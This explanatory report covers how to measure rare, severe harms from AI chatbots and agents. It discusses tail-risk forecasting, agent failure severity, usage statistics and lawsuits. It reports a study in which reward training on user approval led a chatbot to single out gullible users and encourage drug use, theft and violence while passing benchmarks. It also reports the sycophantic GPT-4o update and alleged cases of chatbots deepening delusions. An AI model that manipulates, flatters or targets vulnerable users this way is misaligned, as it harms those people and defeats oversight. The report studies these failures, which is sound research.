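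Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on Claude models, mostly with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for the most dangerous question, the figure was 72%. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 powers of ten), so the forecasts outside the factor of ten must have been wrong by a factor of over 1,000 on average. But most of these errors were in forecasts of tiny probabilities, and the average absolute error was below two percentage points.

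A model's behaviour on typical questions was a poor guide to its behaviour on the most dangerous ones. A simpler forecasting method fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test questions, so ordinary questions largely determine the curve's shape. Its average error was a factor of about 250, and it underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method that uses only the ten highest scores. In forecasts of how many questions would regularly produce the behaviour, the simpler method was wrong by a factor of over 1,000 on average, and the other method by a factor of six or seven.

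To save computation, the main experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, although a model can convey the same information in many ways. A smaller experiment with repeated sampling gave an average error of only 0.17 powers of ten, but it covered 10,000 questions to a single model.

The forecasts also assume that users ask the same kinds of questions as the testers, only more of them. But people who want to misuse a model will change their questions when the first ones fail.

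### Tails that a larger test removes

Zhou shows that a small test can easily produce a false finding about extremes. The study concerns the tail index, which measures how slowly scores become less likely as they get more extreme. A positive index indicates a heavy tail, in which very extreme scores remain fairly likely, and an index of zero indicates a light one. Two models could have the same mean and the same tail average but different tail indices, so the index might reveal a danger that the other two measures don't.

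Zhou measured how toxic a model's answers were, with and without random noise in the model's input, and a large difference in the pilot almost disappeared with more prompts. In the pilot, which used 2,000 prompts, the estimated index was 0.69 without noise and 0.97 with it, which suggested a large increase in extreme behaviour. A standard check of how well the curve fitted the data showed no problem, but the estimates used only the worst 5% of answers, or 100 per condition. With 30,000 prompts, the indices were 0.907 and 0.916, a difference about thirty times smaller.

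In the larger test, the grading program scored toxicity between 0 and 1, and the worst answers clustered near 1. Of the worst 1% of one model's answers, 14% scored above 0.9. This clustering distorted the tail index estimates and made all four models appear to have heavy tails. When Zhou converted the scores to a scale without an upper limit, the indices fell to between −0.18 and 0, and the heavy tails disappeared. Zhou found no evidence that the index distinguishes models once their means and tail averages are known.

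These results concern the shape of the tail, which is much harder to estimate than a tail average but matters for extrapolation. Zhou calculates that reliably detecting a difference of 0.1 between two indices takes about 31,000 prompts for each model, and a difference of 0.05 takes about 126,000. Jones and colleagues need only ten questions because they assume a particular shape instead of estimating it. Their forecasts worked fairly well for deployments up to about 1,000 times the size of the test, the largest they could check. Nobody can check the assumption beforehand for a service that answers billions of questions.

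Grading errors affect tail measures more than the mean. Two wrong grades among 901 hardly change the mean, but they make up more than 4% of the 45 answers in a 5% tail average. Averaging the judges' marks or taking a vote reduces such errors but may discard real warnings. It is better to have people read the answers graded worst, which is feasible because there are few of them. This would correct false alarms but would not find harmful answers that the judges missed.

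### How often an agent fails and how badly

An AI agent that acts on its own can do more damage than a chatbot, because its mistakes include actions. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are benign and some are catastrophic. It measures risk as the probability of a violation times the expected severity when one occurs, the same product that Rabanser and colleagues use in their safety score. This product equals the mean severity over all runs, counting runs without a violation as 0. An agent that commits a violation of severity 1 in 1% of runs therefore has the same risk as one that commits a violation of severity 100 in 0.01% of runs. Reporting the two factors separately would let readers distinguish these agents, but the expected severity is hard to estimate. In 1,000 runs, the second agent would most likely commit no violation, so the severity of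 its violations would remain unknown.

Princeton University's comment on the draft US guidance asks evaluators to go further and report the worst outcomes and the whole distribution of severity. It also asks them to keep severity apart from three other properties:

- consistency, which is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task;
- robustness, which is how well it copes with changed conditions, such as a reworded instruction;
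- predictability, which is whether its stated confidence matches its success.

An agent can behave consistently and still be unsafe, for example by deleting the customer database every time someone asks it to tidy up. Another agent might handle the same request differently each time and never do any damage. A single reliability score that averaged consistency and safety could rank the first agent above the second.

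Repeated runs also affect the choice between mean and median. Suppose two agents each complete 70% of 100 tasks. The first always fails the same 30, and the second has a 30% chance of failing any task on any run. Their mean success rates are equal. If testers run each task five times and keep the median result, the first agent still completes 70 tasks, but the second completes about 84. With enough runs, the second agent's median result would be a success on every task, although it still fails three times in ten. A company could block the first agent from the 30 tasks it cannot do, but it has no such remedy for the second agent, even though that agent scores higher by the median.

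The Princeton comment draws on tests of 14 models with five runs per task. In simulated customer service, a language model checked the full record of each run for broken rules. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds, which a plain success rate would not have revealed. Errors in the benchmark also distorted a reliability measure. Some tasks had wrong answer keys, which made agents that were confident and correct appear overconfident. When the researchers removed those tasks, almost all the predictability scores improved.

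Other industries set limits on catastrophic failure separately from average performance. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, supporting that figure from testing alone would take about three billion hours without such an error. The US nuclear regulator instead models thousands of ways a reactor could fail.

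## Evidence from users: training experiments, usage data and individual cases

The running example assumes that an adviser can help 999 users and ruin one, and that nobody can tell in advance which one. Tests of a model's answers do not show whether real systems do anything similar, because they do not record what happens to users. The most controlled evidence comes from experiments in which language models play the users.

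### Training a model on its users' approval

Companies can train a chatbot on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which cost nothing to collect. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied what happens if some users approve of answers that are bad for them. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose earlier safety training kept it from doing harm in nearly all of their scenarios. In one scenario, a user confides in a therapy chatbot about a temptation such as drug use. Another language model plays the user and rates the chatbot's reply. Training then makes the chatbot more likely to give replies like the approved ones and less likely to give replies like the rejected ones. The updated chatbot talks to new users, and the cycle repeats.

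The researchers made some users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Descriptions of these users hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The other users came across as independent and did not reward harmful replies. When every user was gameable, the chatbot learned within a few cycles to encourage drug use, theft and violence. When only 2% were gameable, the smallest share the researchers name, it still did so with those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also learned to target gameable users when their descriptions did not call them gullible.

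Being a small minority did not protect these users, because training maximises the average rating, and a chatbot that can tell its users apart can raise that average by pleasing each group separately. It can behave in ways that raise its ratings from the 2% without lowering its ratings from the other 98%.

Standard benchmarks for toxic language and sycophancy (the tendency to flatter and agree) did not detect the change. The chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original model, probably because the benchmark questions lacked the cues that set off the behaviour. The rarity of gameable users does not explain the result, since a random sample of 100 of the chatbot's users would have had an 87% chance of including at least one. Mixing safety examples into the training data did little to reduce the harm in the therapy scenario, even when they made up 75% of the data, but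 it did improve the benchmark scores.

A better criterion would not have helped either while the company measured outcomes by ratings. The gameable users gave higher ratings than before, and other users' ratings did not have to fall, so the mean, every quantile and the CVaR could all stay the same or rise. If the company had measured the harm itself, the conditional median could have revealed it, provided the covariates recorded who was gameable and the chatbot harmed more than half of those users. The experiment is a favourable case in that the victims could be identified in advance, which the chatbot had learned to do.

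All of these users were language models. Williams and colleagues argue that the result matters as long as a small minority of real people rate answers this way. There seems to be no published replication with real users, which would repeatedly expose vulnerable people to a chatbot that might learn to harm them. Harmful behaviour also emerged in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, which are still small by current standards.

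### Why comparisons miss the size of a harm

In another common method of training, people see two answers and pick the better one. A reward model then gives each answer $a$ a score $u(a)$ that predicts these choices, usually with the formula

$$\mathbb{P}(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)} + e^{u(b)}},$$

and the company trains the chatbot to give answers with high scores. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what the scores represent when people want different things and the data do not record who they are. They imagine an assistant for college applicants whose customers mostly come from wealthier families. Most customers would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention them less. This is a slight improvement for the majority and a serious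 loss for students who need the grant to afford college.

Suppose a chatbot can give either a flattering or a frank reply to people who ask about a risky plan. Three groups of users judge the replies, and the table shows how each reply would affect them.

| Group | Share of users | Outcome of flattering reply | Outcome of frank reply | Reply they pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users who enjoy praise | 70% | +1 | 0 | Flattering |
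| Users who want criticism | 25% | 0 | +1 | Frank |
| Users in crisis | 5% | −100 | 0 | Frank |

The flattering reply wins 70% of the comparisons, so its score is higher by $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. Its median outcome is also higher, at +1 compared with 0 for the frank reply, but its mean outcome is lower, at −4.3 compared with +0.25. The data don't include the loss of 100, so the scores would be the same if the loss were 1 or a million.

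With more than two possible answers, the method no longer amounts to a simple majority vote. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned scores rank answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that rewards an answer for every rival it beats:

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b).$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible answers and $p(a,b)$ is the share of comparisons with $b$ that $a$ wins.

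The Borda count responds to severity, but crudely. Suppose the example also includes some dull replies, which the first two groups rank last and users in crisis rank between the frank reply and the flattering one. The frank reply then beats each dull reply in 100% of comparisons, and the flattering reply beats each in 95%. The frank reply trails the flattering one by 40 percentage points in their direct contest but gains 5 points for each dull reply, so it comes out ahead if there are more than eight of them. But users can't rank an answer lower than last, so once those in crisis rank the flattering reply last, making its harm worse again makes no difference.

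Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no way of processing the comparisons can always reveal how the answers rank by their mean outcome, even with unlimited comparisons. They also point out that giving extra weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could itself be dangerous.

Their partial remedy is to learn a distribution of scores for each answer and rank answers by a low quantile of that distribution. They tested this on data in which half of the comparisons rewarded helpfulness and half rewarded harmlessness, with no label to show which was which. The reward models then scored pairs of replies, one safe and one harmful, to prompts designed to defeat safety training. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply higher in 25% of pairs. One version of the new method did so in 32% of pairs without the quantile and in 13% with the 1% quantile. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness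 was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

This is a good result for a low quantile, but disagreement was common in the data, since each aim accounted for half of the comparisons. If only one person in 1,000 disagreed, their disagreement would fall outside even a 1% quantile. The comparisons would also not show how badly that person fared.

### An update that passed its tests

OpenAI has described a case in which training on users' ratings contributed to worse behaviour. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal. It believes that this and other changes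 together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

Most of the tests before the launch had looked good:

- The offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, gave generally good results, including those that tested behaviour.
- In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such tests by aggregate ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.
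- Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

No test at this stage measured sycophancy specifically, and the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI trusted the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and later called this the wrong decision.

The episode partly supports the experiments, since rewarding approval in a real product probably pushed the model towards telling people what they wanted to hear. But OpenAI describes a model that had become noticeably more sycophantic in general, and does not report that it singled out vulnerable users. A median could therefore have revealed the problem if somebody had graded typical answers for sycophancy. A tail average of users' ratings might have missed it, because people harmed by flattery may enjoy it at the time. OpenAI gives no number of people harmed and mentions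 no particular victim.

### The same answer for different people

Even an answer that isn't sycophantic can be safe for one person and dangerous for another. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this affects safety scores. The researchers gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro questions about health and money that anyone might ask. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice invented profiles of clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. Highly vulnerable clients had several problems at once, such as debt, isolation and chronic illness.

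Another language model then scored every answer twice on a scale from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). It scored the answer first for a generic user, then for a specific user whose profile it was given. The table gives approximate averages.

| User's vulnerability | Score without the profile | Score with the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 5 to 6 |
| Medium, financial advice | 5 | about the same |
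| Medium, health advice | 5 | 4 |
| High | 5 | 3 |

On this scale, 5 means "safe" and 3 means "somewhat unsafe". The pattern held for all three models and both subjects. An overall score could easily hide it. If one user in 20 is highly vulnerable and has a score of 3, and every other user has a score of 5, the mean is 4.9 and the median is 5.

Real users may mention their circumstances, which would let the model adapt its answer. To test the effect, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts about the user to each question. With five facts, the average score for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, still about one point below the score given without considering the profile. They tried the facts that the professionals considered most relevant and those that regular chatbot users said they would be most likely to share. The choice made no significant difference, probably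 because the lists were so similar. Of the top five facts, an average of 4.5 were the same for health questions and 3.75 for financial ones.

Two people who type the same question belong to the same subgroup if the chatbot has no other information about them, even if one has savings and the other is about to lose a home. No rule can then deliberately give them different answers, whether it uses a mean, a median or a tail average. The chatbot could collect more covariates by asking a question first or using earlier conversations. The second experiment suggests that this would help, but that either a few facts are not enough or the models do not make full use of them.

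The size of the gap is uncertain because the researchers did not check the judge's scores against those of human experts. A judge that reads about a client's debts and illness may lower the score because the client sounds vulnerable, even if the answer would do that client no harm. The study also used only three profiles for each level of vulnerability and theme, and each test covered a single exchange.

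Some harms may take many exchanges to develop. *SimAI* (2026) uses simulated vulnerable users to study AI-associated psychosis, in which a chatbot may reinforce a person's delusions over a long conversation. It found failures similar to those psychologists had found when they played vulnerable users themselves. The paper cautions that these results describe how models respond to simulated people rather than to patients.

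### Signs of distress among ChatGPT's users

Records of real use show how many people might be at risk. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates the share of weekly users whose conversations contain certain warning signs. The last column of the table multiplies these shares by the 1.2 billion weekly users that OpenAI reported in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026), though the shares may have changed since 2025.

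| Sign | Share of weekly users | Number among 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 840,000 |
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.8 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.8 million |

The first two rows do not count people harmed by ChatGPT. Any group of a billion people includes many with psychosis or suicidal thoughts, and some of them will mention it to a chatbot. Comparing users with non-users would not isolate ChatGPT's effect, because distress may lead some people to use it. ChatGPT may also have helped some of them, for instance by directing them to a crisis line. Attachment to ChatGPT could not exist without ChatGPT, but it is not necessarily a severe harm. Some users who come to harm may also show none of these signs.

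The counts are uncertain. OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms for its detection system to find a useful share of the real cases. Because the measured rates are so low, even rare errors can distort them. If the system wrongly flagged 0.035% of all users for psychosis or mania, or about one in 2,900, half of the estimated 0.07% would be false alarms. Missed cases would instead make the estimate too low.

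These shares can't be combined with OpenAI's test results to estimate how many people receive bad answers, because the test deliberately used hard cases. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, the company's automated graders found that the updated GPT-5 behaved as desired 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the previous version. Multiplying the remaining 8% by 840,000 would give about 67,000 people a week, but OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* states that the test's error rates do not represent average traffic. Experts also often disagreed about what a good answer is, with agreement between clinicians ranging from 71% to 77%.

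The three groups overlap, and together they make up at most 0.37% of weekly users. If we ranked all users from most to least distressed, the users at the median, the 5% quantile and the 1% quantile would show none of the three signs, while the user at the 0.1% quantile would show at least one. To detect harm rather than distress with such a quantile, the company would have to measure the chatbot's effect on users.

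### Distorted beliefs in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, come closer to measuring harm. They used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement or lead the user to act against their own values. Claude confirming a delusion about a government plot, for instance, counted as a severe risk to beliefs. They also looked for signs that the distortion had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had written.

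| Finding | Share of conversations | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|
| User severely vulnerable | 0.3% | 300 |
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% | 1,300 |
| Signs that the user's beliefs had become distorted | 0.048% | 2,100 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 5,600 |

Some users came to believe in elaborate conspiracies against them. They ended relationships or confronted the supposed conspirators, and the consequences included financial losses, legal trouble and damage to their health. Others sent Claude's drafts to partners or relatives and immediately regretted it. These descriptions fit rare severe harm better than signs of distress do. But users usually sought confirmation of what they already suspected, and some might have reached the same beliefs without a chatbot.

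Sharma and colleagues think the last two rates are probably lower limits, because people who regret following the chatbot's advice may never return to say so. Classification errors could make the figures too high or too low. In a validation test, over 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, and moderate and severe are one level apart.

Suppose that the 0.048% of conversations with signs of distorted beliefs each caused a loss $L$ and that every other conversation produced a gain of 1. The median would be +1 at any $L$. The mean would turn negative when $L$ exceeded about 2,080, and the 5% CVaR when $L$ exceeded about 103. A sample of about 6,200 conversations would have a 95% chance of including at least one such case. A large chatbot company has far more conversations than that, so its main difficulty is recognising the harm.

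These are rates per conversation, and the share of users affected could be quite different. If every user had 100 conversations a year and the 0.048% were spread at random, nearly 5% of users would have at least one such conversation that year. If the same few users were affected in every conversation they had, the share would be only 0.048%. The researchers analysed each conversation separately, so their data do not show where the true share lies between these figures.

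Conversations with at least a moderate potential for distortion were more common among vulnerable users and among those who were attached to the chatbot or dependent on it. They were also more common when the topic was relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) or health (about 5%) than when it was software development (less than 1%), which made up around 40% of all conversations. A company could use these warning signs to take more care with certain topics or users. If it relied on the conditional median, it would have no reason to do so, since even 8% is far below half, and most of the conversations with this potential may have done no harm.

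Users' ratings are also a poor guide here. In a separate set of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation, as did those in which users had already adopted a distorted belief. Ratings were much lower when users had acted against their own values, probably because many regretted it. Ratings can therefore reflect harms that users notice, but harms they do not notice may look like successes. In the example with three groups, if users in crisis did not notice the harm, they would also pick the flattering reply, which would win 75% of comparisons instead of 70%.

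The researchers also tested a preference model, which Anthropic trains to score answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They took 360 artificial prompts designed to get a chatbot to take over a user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to select the best. The selected answers were about as likely to take over the user's judgement as answers picked at random. On these prompts, the training signal did little to encourage the behaviour and did not discourage it.

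None of these studies measures how much ordinary users gain. Warning signs are rare, so it is plausible that most people come to no serious harm, but the gain of +1 for everyone else in the running example is still an assumption.

### Cases before the courts

Lawsuits against OpenAI allege far more serious harm than a regretted message. In late October 2026, a couple sued the company in California over the death of their daughter, Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, she reduced her daily dose of lamotrigine from 400 milligrams to zero. No court has yet tested the claim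 that this contributed to her death.

In another suit, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. If OpenAI could not have known his plans, nothing it could observe distinguished him from harmless users, as in the running example.

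The case also shows that any criterion based on users' outcomes can miss harm to other people. The victims of a shooting may not be users of the chatbot, so their losses may not appear in anyone's $Y$. An analyst would have to add those losses explicitly.

Other plaintiffs say the danger was visible. A Californian with bipolar disorder alleges that he shared his delusions with ChatGPT and that it deepened them and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. If his account is accurate, the conversation contained the warning. A company may receive such information too late to use it in deciding whether to offer someone the product, but it can still change how the chatbot responds.

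Most of this litigation is at an early stage. Eight state attorneys general filed suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly accusing it of making unfounded claims about safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Florida had sued in June. Many of the private cases in California now proceed together as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431, which included 33 cases on 1 December, according to the San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). It is still unclear whether the law can hold the company responsible (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*).

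The number of lawsuits is weak evidence of how often such harm occurs. Thirty-three cases among 1.2 billion weekly users is one for every 36 million, but the true rate could be higher or lower, because many people who suffer harm never sue and some who sue may be wrong about the cause. Before a judgment, the cases also do not establish that the chatbot caused the harm, since nobody observed what would have happened without it.

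The cases do show how severe the possible harm is. A company that takes the allegations seriously needs an outcome scale that extends to death.
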